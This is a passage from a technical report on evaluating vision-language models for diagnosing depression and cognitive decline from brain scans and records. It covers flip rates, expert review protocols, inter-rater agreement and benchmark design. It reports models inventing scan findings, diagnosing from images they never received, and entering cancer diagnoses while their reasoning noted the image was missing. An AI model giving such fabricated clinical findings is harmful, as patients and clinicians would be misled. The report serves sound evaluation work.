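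A workable limit on instability should be based on harm to patients, such as the number of correct diagnoses lost. Among 90 patients, GPT-5.4 lost three correct diagnoses when the T2 slices were reversed, or 33 per 1,000. MedGemma lost 24 when the labels were reversed, or 267 per 1,000. Clinicians would find it much harder to set an acceptable flip rate than to judge whether losing 33 correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients is tolerable, either for software that only decides which scan a radiologist reads first or for software that helps to choose treatment.

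The calculation also has to include how often scan requests suggest the wrong disease. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 requests at a hospital do, which is plausible because doctors order scans when they are unsure. At the failure rates that Zhao and colleagues found with a misleading history, GPT-5.4 would misinterpret 28 to 59 of those 200 scans and Neuro-VL 8 to 27. Some of these errors would happen with a correct history too. The hospital can estimate its own figure by comparing past requests with the final diagnoses.

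Developers can prevent some flips by having the software always sort the slices in the same direction and list the labels in the same order. They can also run each case in both orders and return "unsure" when the answers differ. For MedGemma on T2 scans with reversed labels, that would mean "unsure" for at least 61 of 90 patients, which would make the product useless but expose its weakness. Fixing the order hides the weakness and leaves the diagnosis dependent on an arbitrary choice, so the evaluator should still test both orders and report the result.

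Abstention needs two limits, on how often the model may diagnose a patient when evidence is missing and on how often it may abstain when the evidence is complete. Tightening one limit makes the other harder to meet. A memory clinic with specialists might accept many abstentions, since each one only sends the patient to the doctor who would have seen them anyway. A hospital without a neuroradiologist might accept fewer, because an abstention there could mean a long wait or a transfer.

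The developer should not set these limits, because it gains from lenient ones and usually has some idea how its model will perform. The clinicians who would act on the output should help set them because they know what happens after a wrong diagnosis or an unnecessary "unsure", and patients or their representatives should have a say because they bear the consequences. The developer should list how the input can vary in the finished product, and an independent evaluator can then measure the ordinary variation between identical runs. All of them should agree on the limits in writing before anyone sees the test results. Otherwise the limits are likely to be chosen so that the model passes, for example by allowing 50 lost diagnoses per 1,000 for a model that loses 40.

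## Expert review of diagnoses and explanations

Before clinicians can agree on how many lost diagnoses are tolerable, an expert has to judge how a lost diagnosis would affect a patient. Someone who knows the disorder also has to review the explanation that a vision-language model gives for its label. The reviewer checks whether the explanation makes sense and matches the record and the scan, and judges what would happen if a colleague acted on it. Approving the explanation does not establish why the model produced that label.

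The word "faithfulness" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In expert ratings, an explanation is faithful if it sticks to the supplied input, while in research on how models work, it is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. A model can quote a patient's questionnaire correctly even if those answers had no effect on its label. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) follows earlier work in separating the second meaning from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a reader. Experts are good judges of plausibility and of agreement with the input, but finding out what produced the answer requires changing the input.

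### One psychologist and 48 explanations

Vu and Balloccu asked a clinical psychologist to rate 48 explanations from FOR2107 written by Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model whose F1 had risen most when the prompt mentioned a scan. Half were based on the record alone and half on the full set of inputs, including the scan mention, the plot and the regional volumes. The psychologist scored each explanation from 1 to 4, in half points, on three criteria. One was faithfulness to the input, where 1 meant severe fabrication and 4 meant no unverified additions.

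| Explanations (12 in each group) | Faithfulness to the input | Clinical accuracy and safety | Diagnostic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only, control | 2.17 | 2.25 | 2.46 |
| Record only, depression | 2.08 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| Full inputs, control | 2.79 | 2.63 | 2.96 |
| Full inputs, depression | 2.83 | 2.46 | 2.83 |

No average score reached 3, the researchers' cutoff for acceptable, although nobody has validated that cutoff clinically. The model kept including clinical details that the psychologist could not verify, even when it had the scan data.

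The ratings were nevertheless higher with the full inputs on every criterion. However, the mention, the plot and the volumes were all added together, and the psychologist did not rate explanations written with the mention alone or with an unrelated image. It is therefore unclear which addition made the difference, or whether the scan improved the model's reasoning. The comparison of F1 with and without the full inputs has the same flaw.

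Longer inputs also make it easier to score well on faithfulness. If the model writes that a patient's frontal cortex is small, the statement is a fabrication when the prompt contains no scan data, but it may be correct when the prompt lists 48 regional volumes. The rating then improves even if the volumes had no effect on the model's label.

More accurate labels cannot explain the whole rise in ratings. The earlier counts showed many false positives with the full inputs and none with the record alone. So whether the study's groups are based on the true or predicted diagnosis, the labels in one group became less reliable while that group's ratings rose.

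Because the study used a single rater, it also cannot show whether another psychologist would have agreed. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.7, the difference between the means of two sets of 24 would have a standard error of about 0.2, so a gap of nearly 0.7 in faithfulness is probably more than chance for this rater, though it could still reflect the rater's preferences. Hiding the test condition would not have helped much, because an explanation that cites brain volumes reveals it. Clinical psychologists are not usually trained to read MRI scans, so a different expert was needed to judge claims about the plot. Vu and Balloccu fairly call the study preliminary and its scores descriptive.

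Adding images can also lower expert ratings. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* cites an earlier study by the same group, in which radiologists rated GPT-4 Turbo's answers to Japanese radiology exam questions significantly worse when the model had the images. The group attributed this to the model's poor interpretation of images. The lower ratings may mean that the images did influence the text but made it worse.

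### Convincing explanations of missing images

Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the descriptions models wrote with an image and without one, and concluded that readers cannot tell from the reasoning alone when a model is describing an image it was never given. In *CheXthought* (2026), every model tested reported findings every time the researchers withheld the chest X-ray.

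Models can invent diagnoses that fit the patient. Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, asked three commercial models to describe a scan and give a final diagnosis, falsely stating that an image was attached. Most requests also gave the patient's age, sex and race. For a brain MRI, GPT-5.4 diagnosed multiple sclerosis in 72 of 100 answers about a 32-year-old white woman, and glioma in 63 of 100 answers about a 65-year-old white man. Claude Opus 4.7 never named a disease for the missing brain MRI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never did. Multiple sclerosis is a sensible guess for a young woman with a neurological complaint, so a neurologist reading GPT-5.4's answer would have little reason to doubt it.

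Reviewers have to read every part of the output. When Vohra asked Claude about a "skin mole" on a 65-year-old white man without providing an image, it diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 answers. In 62 of those, Claude noted in its written reasoning that the image was missing but still entered melanoma in the separate diagnosis field. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have counted these answers as refusals, while hospital software that reads only the diagnosis field would have recorded a cancer. Changing "mole" to "lesion" in the request made Claude refuse all 100 times, so a review based on one wording could have missed the fault.

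Explanations can be generic even when the model receives an image. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) reports that when researchers masked the lesion in a photograph of a melanoma, MedGemma tended to give a stock explanation for basal cell carcinoma, a different skin cancer.

### Training a model to stop mentioning the scan

If a model's explanations contain unsupported claims about MRI, a developer may try to train it not to make them. Vu and Balloccu tried this with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using a form of preference training. The method takes pairs of answers to the same case and makes the model more likely to give the chosen answer and less likely to give the rejected one.

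The researchers built 17,202 pairs from the 12 models' answers on OASIS-3. In each pair, the chosen answer had the correct label and came from a run with the record alone, while the rejected answer mentioned MRI findings, regional volumes or similar data. The researchers did not check whether these mentions were accurate, so the training also penalised correct statements about scan data that the model had received.

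They then tested the trained model on FOR2107, the depression cohort, which had supplied none of the pairs.

| Inputs | F1 before training | F1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | 0.153 | 0.459 |
| Record and scan mention | 0.728 | 0.496 |
| Record, mention, plot and volumes | 0.723 | 0.477 |

After training, the explanations no longer mentioned MRI, and the effect on F1 of mentioning a scan in the prompt shrank from 0.575 to 0.037. A smaller effect is desirable because the mention contains no information about the patient, but the trained model scored much worse than before whenever the prompt mentioned a scan. All three of its scores are below the 0.57 that labelling everyone depressed would get. Its higher score with the record alone may only reflect a shift in threshold.

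Vu and Balloccu offer two explanations. The first, entanglement, is that the model's tendency to write about MRI and the shift in its labels after a scan is mentioned may depend on the same internal processes, so suppressing one also suppresses the other. If so, the high scores before training came partly from the prompt's wording, and training removed that effect. The second, surface suppression, is that the model may have learned only to avoid certain words. F1 may then have fallen because the model lost a useful signal in the text, while whatever made it sensitive to the scan mention remained.

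The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Chosen answers were always correct and never came from a run that mentioned a scan, so the training rewarded accuracy and not mentioning MRI at the same time. Separating the two would require a balanced set that also includes correct answers that mention MRI and wrong answers that do not. The researchers considered generating more answers at random, editing existing ones or writing synthetic ones, but each option has drawbacks, and the last two would need extensive expert annotation. An easier partial check would be to repeat their earlier measurement of how the mention of MRI shifts the model's internal values. If the shift is as large after training as before, surface suppression becomes more likely.

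The psychologist did not rate the trained model's explanations. They might well have scored higher because they no longer contained a whole class of unverifiable claims, and a hospital comparing the two versions by their explanations could then have preferred the one with the lower F1. The evaluator therefore has to repeat the tests with the scan mention and the swapped scans after any training that targets explanations. If the developer trained on expert ratings, a new group of experts should do the final review.

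### Testing explanations by changing the input

A better test of an explanation is to change the evidence it refers to and see what happens to the answer, confidence and explanation together. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) did this with four open-weight models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The models rated breast density or assigned a BI-RADS category, the standard code for what a mammogram shows and what should happen next. They also scored their confidence in each option from 0 to 100 and explained their choice in one sentence. The researchers replaced the mammogram with an unrelated photograph or a blank image, removed it, reworded the question, or shuffled the options.

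Answers and explanations mostly agreed, but both were often wrong. On the BI-RADS questions from one screening collection, both were wrong for 56% of MedGemma's readable answers and 92% of Qwen's. Fewer than 5% of answers were wrong but had an explanation that pointed to the right category. A reviewer who approves an explanation because it fits the diagnosis will therefore approve many errors.

One case shows why the reviewer has to look at the image as well. The correct category was 0, which means that the patient needs more imaging. InternVL and MedGemma both misread the mammogram and described the breast as normal, which would be category 1. MedGemma answered 1, which is scored as wrong although it follows from its description. InternVL answered 0, which is scored as right although it contradicts its description.

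Confidence did not fall when evidence was removed. For BI-RADS, MedGemma gave its chosen category a confidence of about 95 even without a valid mammogram, and it never chose "none of the above". The models tested were small and did worse on BI-RADS than always giving the most common category, so the rates may not apply to stronger models. The method can be used with any model that reports an answer, a confidence and a reason.

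Kamalov used a similar design for dementia. A conventional model predicted whether people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease within three years. A separate method calculated how much each test had contributed to the prediction, and a language model turned the result into a report. All 307 participants had complete data, so Kamalov could hide expensive tests, such as amyloid PET, and later restore them to see whether the prediction changed.

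Without special instructions, the open-weight language models mentioned missing tests in 48% of cases. Listing the missing tests in the prompt raised this to 88%. Statements about whether a missing test would change the prediction were right 27% to 41% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Software that checked these statements against the prediction model raised accuracy to 69% for the open-weight models and 99.9% for a commercial model. A neurologist could not have corrected the statements by reading the report, because they described how the prediction model would behave, which can only be checked by running it.

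When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, as Chen and colleagues' Alzheimer's system does, the reasoning could at least influence the diagnosis. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of scoring guides, describes an experiment in which Afolabi and colleagues deleted individual reasoning steps from answers to multiple-choice questions. Only about 10% of the steps affected the answer on their own, and deleting steps improved predictions about as often as it harmed them. The experiment was small, but it suggests that an expert who checks every step may spend most of their time on steps that made no difference to the answer.

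Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the model's answer, have the same weakness. For *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026), five clinicians compared pairs of heatmaps for 20 cases and chose the one in each pair that looked more "clinically reasonable and trustworthy". The heatmaps were in random order, and the clinicians didn't know which version of the model had produced each one. The blinding was good, but the clinicians' choices measure only how plausible the heatmaps looked. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested chest X-ray heatmaps more directly by covering each X-ray one patch at a time, 256 patches in all, to find which ones changed the answer. It also compared the heatmaps with areas that radiologists had outlined and with randomly placed boxes. Every vision-language model tested failed at least one of these tests, while conventional X-ray classifiers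 passed them all.

### Asking the model how much it used the image

It would be much simpler to ask the model how much it relied on the image. Sussan, Brawley and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions*, gave GPT-4V 29 cases with brain images, a short history and four possible diagnoses. For each case, the model also had to state what percentage of its decision came from the image and the text. It chose the right diagnosis in 22 cases (76%) and, on average, attributed 66% of each decision to the image.

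That figure is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Schramm and colleagues, in which the same model did far better with a written description than with the images alone. The cases and answer formats differed, but Schramm and colleagues measured the contribution by removing inputs, whereas Sussan and colleagues recorded the model's own estimate of it. Sussan and colleagues warn that the percentages may be an after-the-fact rationalisation, and they ran no text-only or image-only condition to test this.

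The stated image share was higher for wrong answers (77%) than for right ones (63%), and it was at least 70% for all seven wrong answers. Sussan and colleagues suggest showing the percentages to clinicians as a warning. The idea deserves a larger test, because the percentages could predict errors even if they don't accurately describe how the model works. But seven errors are too few to set a threshold, and a clinician who sees "66% image" on a screen will probably take it as a measurement. The product should not display the percentages until someone has checked them against runs with the image removed.

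### Grading harm

Experts are hardest to replace in judging harm. *Evaluating the diagnostic accuracy of vision language models for neuroradiological image interpretation* (Meddeb, Rangus and colleagues, November 2025) compared five models with five neuroradiologists on 100 brain and spine cases from Radiopaedia, a public teaching site. Each case had one to four images and a history that averaged nine words. The models named a most probable diagnosis and two alternatives, while the neuroradiologists named one diagnosis without looking anything up.

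Two neuroradiologists then graded each model's most probable diagnosis. They counted a diagnosis as harmful if it missed an urgent condition such as a stroke (treatment delay), confused a benign lesion with a malignant one (misclassification), or could lead to an unnecessary invasive procedure (overdiagnosis). They also recorded errors in the models' descriptions, including findings that were not in the image.

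| | Correct diagnosis | Harmful, all types | Treatment delay | Misclassification | Invented findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroradiologists (average) | 86.2% | 15% | 2% | 11% | Not graded |
| Gemini 2.0 | 35% | 28% | 16% | 11% | 17% |
| OpenAI o1 | 27% | 37% | 16% | 21% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 24% | 30% | 14% | 16% | 26% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 23% | 32% | 17% | 14% | 23% |
| Grok-2-vision | 9% | 45% | 28% | 17% | 42% |

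The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to current ones. The expert grading is still useful because it adds information that accuracy leaves out. OpenAI's o1 was right slightly more often than Llama but gave more harmful answers. With 100 cases that difference could be chance, since even Gemini's 28% has a confidence interval of roughly 20% to 38%. Still, a hospital choosing between two such models would want to compare both accuracy and harm.

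Between 35% and 72% of the models' answers described the imaging findings inaccurately. The models confused left with right and placed lesions in the wrong lobe, errors that would also matter to a treating doctor.

Several features of the study may have affected the grades. The graders knew whether each answer came from a person or a model, and may have been stricter with the models. The article states that the neuroradiologist who chose the cases took no part in the scoring, but its methods section lists the same person as one of the two harm graders. OpenAI's o1 first judged whether each diagnosis, including its own, was correct, although two authors checked the results. The neuroradiologists' harm rate of 15% is also slightly higher than their error rate of 13.8%, even though nearly every harmful answer under these definitions should also be wrong. Reconciling the two figures would require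 the underlying counts.

A neuroradiologist also picked the images that showed the abnormality clearly, which is part of the diagnostic work. No case was normal, so the very low overdiagnosis rates (at most 1% for the models) do not show that overdiagnosis would be rare in a clinic where many scans are normal.

The harm categories suit tumours and strokes better than depression. Confusing bipolar disorder with major depression can lead to the wrong drug, even though it involves no malignant lesion or invasive procedure. Each intended use therefore needs its own definitions of harm.

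### How far two graders agree

Two experts will sometimes agree by luck, particularly when most answers fall into one category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Meddeb and colleagues report a kappa of 0.64 for harm (interval 0.51 to 0.77) and 0.72 for error types, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement. A kappa of 0.64 can still leave many disagreements. If both graders called 34% of answers harmful, the average across the five models, they would agree by chance on 0.34² + 0.66², or 55%, of answers. A kappa of 0.64 would then mean that they agreed on about 84 answers in 100 and disagreed on 16, far more than the two-point difference between Gemini's and Llama's harm rates. The graders settled their differences by discussion, so the final figures don't show how much they depended on which grader was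 persuaded.

Kappa can also mislead when harm is rare. If two graders each call 5% of answers harmful and agree on 92%, they would be expected to agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is only 0.16. The raw agreement comes almost entirely from the harmless answers. Evaluators should publish kappa, the raw agreement and the full table of one grader's ratings against the other's. For a scale from 1 to 4, a weighted kappa is better because it treats a three-point disagreement as worse than a one-point disagreement.

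Adding graders makes the average rating more dependable. With R for the reliability of one grader and k for the number of graders, the standard formula is

reliability of the average = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

If a single grader's reliability R is 0.64, the reliability of the average grade is 0.78 with two graders, 0.84 with three and 0.90 with five. Three is a reasonable minimum, since it also allows a majority when two disagree. Adding graders does not remove an error that they all share. For example, three psychiatrists who rely on the same questionnaire answers may all be wrong about the same patient.

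Language models can take over some of the routine work. Nam and colleagues used a rule-based program to identify which category each explanation supported. On 120 explanations, it matched a person who had not seen its output 80.8% of the time (kappa 0.78), and a language model did about as well. On a sample of about 8,000, the program and the language model agreed on only about 71%, and on 58% for one model's BI-RADS explanations. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026), which concerns radiology reports, suggests that finding clinical mistakes is harder still. Experts should therefore grade harm themselves and check a sample of anything that software has sorted.

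### A review protocol

Each claim should go to someone qualified to check it. For a depression model, a psychiatrist should judge the diagnosis and the potential harm, and a clinical psychologist should judge the use of questionnaires. For a cognitive decline model, a neurologist or old-age psychiatrist can replace the psychiatrist, and a neuropsychologist can replace the clinical psychologist. For both models, neuroradiologists should check every statement about the scan. Three experts should independently grade the answers to each kind of question, and a fourth should decide any cases they still dispute. None of them should have built the model or chosen the test cases.

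The order in which they see the material matters, because people who have read a confident answer find it hard to form their own. For *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026), two clinicians first diagnosed 96 cases from the history and images alone, and only afterwards received the reference answer and checked each case for consistency. A product review can extend this to three rounds:

1. The experts read the record and scan, write down a diagnosis and list the findings, without the model's output.
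2. They receive the model's complete output, including any separate diagnosis field, and check each claim against the record and scan.
3. They learn the reference diagnosis and grade the harm that would follow if a clinician acted on the output.

In the second round, some explanations should come from human experts and be edited into the same format, so that the graders cannot tell them apart from the model's. About a tenth of the cases should appear twice, to measure how consistent each grader is.

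Checking each claim in an explanation is more informative than scoring the explanation as a whole. The graders need a guide with examples, and they should practise using it on cases outside the test set. The example here uses the 41-year-old woman who, according to her record, often feels like an outsider.

| Claim in the explanation | What the input contains | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| She feels excluded by others | The questionnaire item | Supported |
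| She sleeps badly | Nothing about sleep | Added |
| She has close friends who support her | Answers that show the opposite | Contradicted |
| Her frontal cortex is reduced | No scan | Invented scan finding |
| Her frontal cortex is reduced, which indicates depression | A scan that does show a low volume | Finding supported, conclusion not justified |

The last row needs two grades because the inference can be wrong even when the measurement is right. The FOR2107 results showed that no single brain measure justifies a diagnosis of depression.

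Harm needs a separate scale, with examples for each disorder.

| Grade | Likely result of acting on the answer | Depression | Cognitive decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Care does not change | Wrong detail in an otherwise sound explanation | Same |
| Minor | An extra visit or harmless test | A healthy person has a second interview | A healthy person repeats a memory test |
| Serious | Months of wrong treatment or delay | A person with bipolar disorder gets an antidepressant alone | A vitamin B12 deficiency goes untreated |
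| Critical | Death or permanent injury is a realistic possibility | A severely depressed person goes home without help | A subdural haematoma on the scan goes unmentioned |

Experts' time is limited, so the sample should favour confident errors. Clinicians are least likely to catch these because people tend to rely too much on software output that is worded confidently. Nam and colleagues define a confident error as a wrong answer with a stated confidence of at least 90 out of 100. Token probabilities are preferable to stated confidence where the model provides them. The graders should not know that the sample favours errors.

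Suppose a test of 1,000 patients produces 60 confident errors. A random sample of 200 would include about 12 of them. Reviewing all 60, plus 140 of the remaining 940 patients at random, gives a much better picture of the dangerous cases, but the evaluator then has to weight the results. If the experts find an invented scan finding in 30 of the 60 and in 14 of the 140, the raw rate is 44 in 200, or 22%. The estimate for all patients is

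0.06 × 50% + 0.94 × 10% = 12.4%

Experts can also help test whether explanations depend on the scan. The swap test produces one explanation from the patient's own scan and another from someone else's. A neuroradiologist sees the patient's own scan with both explanations, in random order, and picks the one that describes it. Guessing would be right half the time, so in 100 pairs at least 61 correct choices would be needed to rule out chance at the usual significance threshold. The test works best for visible findings such as a tumour or marked atrophy. Even a perfect result would show only that the scan affects the explanation. Its effect on the diagnosis still has to be measured from the label probabilities in the swap test. When a test of this kind uses altered scans, an expert also has to confirm that they really lack the finding, as a neuroradiologist did for Khoramfar and colleagues.

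The review group needs the power to stop deployment, written into the contract before the review begins. Otherwise, a hospital that has already paid for the system can note the experts' concerns and deploy it anyway. The process should pause if at least two graders confirm even one critical error, or if the model invents a scan finding in a case where it received no scan. It should not resume until the developer has found the cause. Even if the group finds no critical errors in a random sample of 200 patients, the true rate could still be up to about 1.5%, so the group should state in advance whether that is acceptable for the intended use. The fee for the review should not depend on the outcome. If the model or prompt changes after a pause, the system should go through the earlier tests and the expert review again.

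The expert group can block a model that has passed every other test. But high ratings from experts should never be enough to approve a model that gives the same diagnoses when it receives the wrong patient's scan, in cases where the right answer depends on the scan.

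## How far results from open-weight models and two-way tasks carry over

Vu and Balloccu tested open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters, and every answer was one of two labels. Their results therefore carry over only partly to much larger commercial models and to diagnosing patients, which is not the same as choosing between "depressed" and "control". Model size matters mostly for how often a model misuses the scan, and the two-way choice matters mostly for how accurate a model would be in a clinic.

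### Larger models and the scan mention

Vu and Balloccu tested four model families at more than one size. The table shows how much F1 changed when the prompt said that MRI data were available but supplied none.

| Model | Change in F1, FOR2107 | Change in F1, OASIS-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +0.575 | +0.327 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | +0.071 | −0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | +0.016 | −0.008 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | −0.266 | −0.062 |
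| Qwen3-VL-32B | +0.079 | +0.185 |
| Ministral-3-3B | +0.416 | +0.037 |
| Ministral-3-14B | +0.092 | −0.047 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | +0.255 | +0.020 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | +0.170 | −0.189 |

On depression, the mention affected the largest model in every family less than the smallest, which supports the company's objection. On cognitive decline, that was true only of Qwen2.5. F1 also doesn't show how badly the mention affected Ministral-3-14B on OASIS-3. Adding the mention to the record raised the share of people the model labelled as being in decline from about 19% to more than 90%, and its accuracy fell from 77.9% to 42.6%.

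Model size was no better a guide in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. Without the X-rays, MedGemma-1.5-4B kept 42.4% of its correct answers, while Mistral-Small-4-119B, which is about 30 times larger, kept 86.0%. With the X-rays missing, Gemma-4-26B declined to answer any question about whether a finding was present, as a hospital would want.

### Evidence from commercial models

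Vu and Balloccu did not test any closed models, but other experiments have found related faults in much stronger systems. Leading commercial models described images they had never received and followed other patients' reports. Most recently, Gurram and colleagues found that nine commercial models, including Gemini 4 Argon, often reported lesions that software had erased. These experiments make the same fault plausible in a commercial model, but they do not show how large it would be, because none of them measured how mentioning a scan affects a psychiatric diagnosis.

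Published tests also lag behind the models on sale. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, 2026), published at the end of October, tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models, all of which have since been replaced by newer versions. The test used 839 questions from Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training, and the best configuration answered 94.8% correctly. For questions that came with an image, the odds of a correct answer were about a third of those for other questions when the models received the image, and about a ninth when they did not. The images therefore seem to have helped, though each configuration ran only once.

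A product can also behave better than the models inside it. Asadi and colleagues describe a heart-imaging system that combines several vision-language models and checks their answers against altered inputs and against each other. Each model sometimes described images that were missing, but the combined system never did, and its diagnostic accuracy did not fall. The evaluator therefore has to test the finished product, including its software checks, as well as the model.

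### What evaluators can measure without the weights

Vu and Balloccu name the exact version of every open-weight model they used, so others can rerun the same files years later. They also followed the diagnosis through the 36 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with a "logit lens", which converts the numbers at each layer into the words the model would be most likely to produce if it answered at that point. The diagnosis label had almost no weight until about layer 32, and from there it rose higher with the scan mention than without it. A closed service doesn't allow this measurement and may return only text. The company may also resize the images, add its own instructions to the prompt or replace the model under the same name, and the evaluator may have no way to find out. Asadi and colleagues found that the means of access matters too when they tried the ordinary chat websites.

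The scan-mention and scan-swap tests need only the labels, so they also work on a closed model. If the service allows random sampling, the evaluator can also estimate a label's probability p by running the same case n times and counting the answers. The standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

When a probability near 0.5 is estimated from repeated runs, its standard error is 0.10 with 25 runs and 0.025 with 400. Running 1,000 patients 25 times on each of five versions of the prompt would take 125,000 requests, so an evaluator may prefer to repeat runs only for a random subsample of patients.

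### How Neuro-VL was built

Neuro-VL is evidence that open-weight models are not necessarily weak. Anyone can download its weights for non-commercial use, and its language model has only 8 billion parameters, but it outperformed GPT-5.4 on a benchmark from Neuro-VL's own developers.

Zhao and colleagues collected 961,683 head and neck studies (421,457 MRI and 540,226 CT) from 440,236 patients at Michigan Medicine, a university health system. Each study is one examination, often with several scans, and has a radiologist's report. The researchers used 911,506 of the studies for training. They first trained an image encoder to match scans with summaries of their reports. They then connected it to Qwen3-8B, an existing language model, and trained the combined model on 740,000 questions and answers that OpenAI's GPT-5 models had written from the reports. They used another 230,000 examples to train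 it to compare earlier and later scans.

Early versions of the model, though trained on nearly a million studies, had faults much like those in Vu and Balloccu's small models. Specialists found that the answers depended on the wording of the question and answer options. The model also described findings on types of scan it had not received, such as diffusion images. Zhao and colleagues then trained it to list the available scans, describe the findings, and only then answer. They report that listing the scans made its references to them more accurate.

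### The 15.9-point lead over GPT-5.4

Zhao and colleagues also built the benchmark, NeuroBench. It has 31,975 fixed-answer questions in 17 groups, which count equally towards the average. Neuro-VL led GPT-5.4 by 15.9 percentage points and was ahead in 16 of the 17 groups.

| Source of the questions | Questions | Groups | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 models, working from radiology reports | 8,524 | 12 | 71% |
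| Diagnoses and lesion outlines in 20 public MRI collections | 7,463 | 3 | 18% |
| Diagnostic labels in two public head CT collections | 15,988 | 2 | 12% |

Language models wrote 27% of the questions, but those questions account for 71% of the average. Neuro-VL had trained on questions that the same family of models wrote from the same kind of report, so it may have learned patterns in how they phrase questions and answers. Such patterns can raise scores substantially, as they did for the small text-only model that beat radiologists on chest X-ray questions.

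The source of the questions seems to affect how well the models score at locating an abnormality. On CT scans from Michigan, where the questions came from reports, Neuro-VL scored 90.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 57.5%. On the public MRI collections, where the answers came from lesion outlines, GPT-5.4 averaged about 92% and Neuro-VL about 91%. This was the only group in which GPT-5.4 scored higher. However, Zhao and colleagues used only scans with lesions larger than the median in each collection, which made the task easier for both models, and GPT-5.4 may have been trained on some of these scans. Neuro-VL also scored higher on both CT collections, where no language model had written the questions, so familiar phrasing cannot fully explain its advantage.

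Testing the model without images would help to settle this, but Zhao and colleagues do not report such a test. They removed the model's written reasoning, its list of scans and the reason for the examination, and they compared the full model with its image encoder alone. The language model never answered without a scan in these comparisons.

The earlier test with misleading questions provides some of the missing evidence. Neuro-VL scored 95.1% when the question named the right disease and 90.2% when it named the wrong one. Given the test's mix of gliomas and infarcts, a model that ignored the scan and matched the first score could have scored at most about 11% when the question named the wrong disease. The same limit for GPT-5.4 is about 1%, and it scored 44.5%, so both models used the scans. However, the lesions were visible, and the models only had to choose between two very different diseases.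 NeuroBench does not cover depression, and its results are not evidence that a scan can reveal it.

### NeuroVFM and Prima

NeuroVFM, one of two earlier models from the same Michigan laboratory, learned from 5.24 million MRI and CT volumes in 566,915 studies, according to *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026). It learned by predicting hidden parts of a scan from the visible parts. It scored 23.0 points below Neuro-VL on NeuroBench, but that score depends on GPT-5.4 as well, because NeuroVFM writes findings and does not answer questions, so GPT-5.4 read the findings and chose the answers.

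Other groups now build on NeuroVFM. *DS@GT ARC at MEDIQA-CORE-Task-1 2026* (2026), an entry in a contest on classifying brain tumours, reports that the contest's data set included image features extracted with NeuroVFM. A system built on these features also misses whatever NeuroVFM fails to detect.

Training a model in one health system can also make it look better on that system's scans than on scans from other systems. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) presents Neuro-JEPA, a competing model from New York University. Neuro-JEPA beat NeuroVFM by a much larger margin on scans from New York University than on those from Massachusetts General Hospital.

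Prima is the most useful of these models for judging two-way tests, because its developers tested it on ordinary patients. Lyu, Harake and colleagues (2025), in *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data*, trained it on more than 220,000 MRI studies. They ran it on scans from all 29,435 patients who had a brain MRI in the health system over one year, without using the results in care. Prima scored each of 52 diagnoses separately, so a patient could receive more than one. The average AUC was 0.90 from the scans alone and 0.92 when Prima also had the patient's history and the reason for the scan. For individual diagnoses, AUC ranged from 0.78 for arachnoid cysts to nearly 1 for high-grade gliomas.

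The scan accounts for most of Prima's performance, the reverse of the pattern in depression. This is partly because GPT-4 extracted the labels from radiologists' reports on the same scans. Testing the history alone would show how many diagnoses a doctor could have guessed before the scan.

### Healthy controls and ordinary patients

FOR2107 is a case-control study, which means researchers recruited people with a disorder and compared them with people without it. This design is efficient for research, but it leaves out many of the patients who are difficult to diagnose. Doctors need help with a patient who may have depression, bipolar disorder, an anxiety disorder, early dementia or an underactive thyroid, but they seldom need help telling a severely depressed person from a healthy volunteer.

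In Vu and Balloccu's test, a model would have to label a person with bipolar disorder either depressed or "Control (no disorder detected)", and both would be wrong. The test includes no such patients, so it cannot measure how often that happens. Adding even one realistic alternative can make a task much harder. MEMOIR-VLM's balanced accuracy was 23 points lower with three possible diagnoses than with two, although part of that drop occurs because random guesses are right less often with three options.

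Many patients have more than one disorder (comorbidity). The FOR2107 records that Vu and Balloccu turned into text state whether a person currently has a specific phobia, an eating disorder or an alcohol use disorder. If none of the controls had these conditions, as the label "no disorder detected" suggests, a "yes" in any of those fields would mean the person was in the depression group. In a clinic, many people with a phobia or an eating disorder are not depressed, and a model that relied on this clue would mislabel them. Comparing these fields between the two groups would show how well they predict the label.

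Allowing a system to give several diagnoses at once avoids forced choices but creates more opportunities for false positives. Suppose a system checks for 52 disorders, a patient has one of them, and specificity is 95% for each of the others. Such a patient would receive about 2.6 false diagnoses on average (51 × 0.05). If the errors were independent, 93% of these patients would receive at least one. A specificity that looks good in a two-way test may therefore be far too low for a system that checks for many disorders.

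### The same model where depression is rarer

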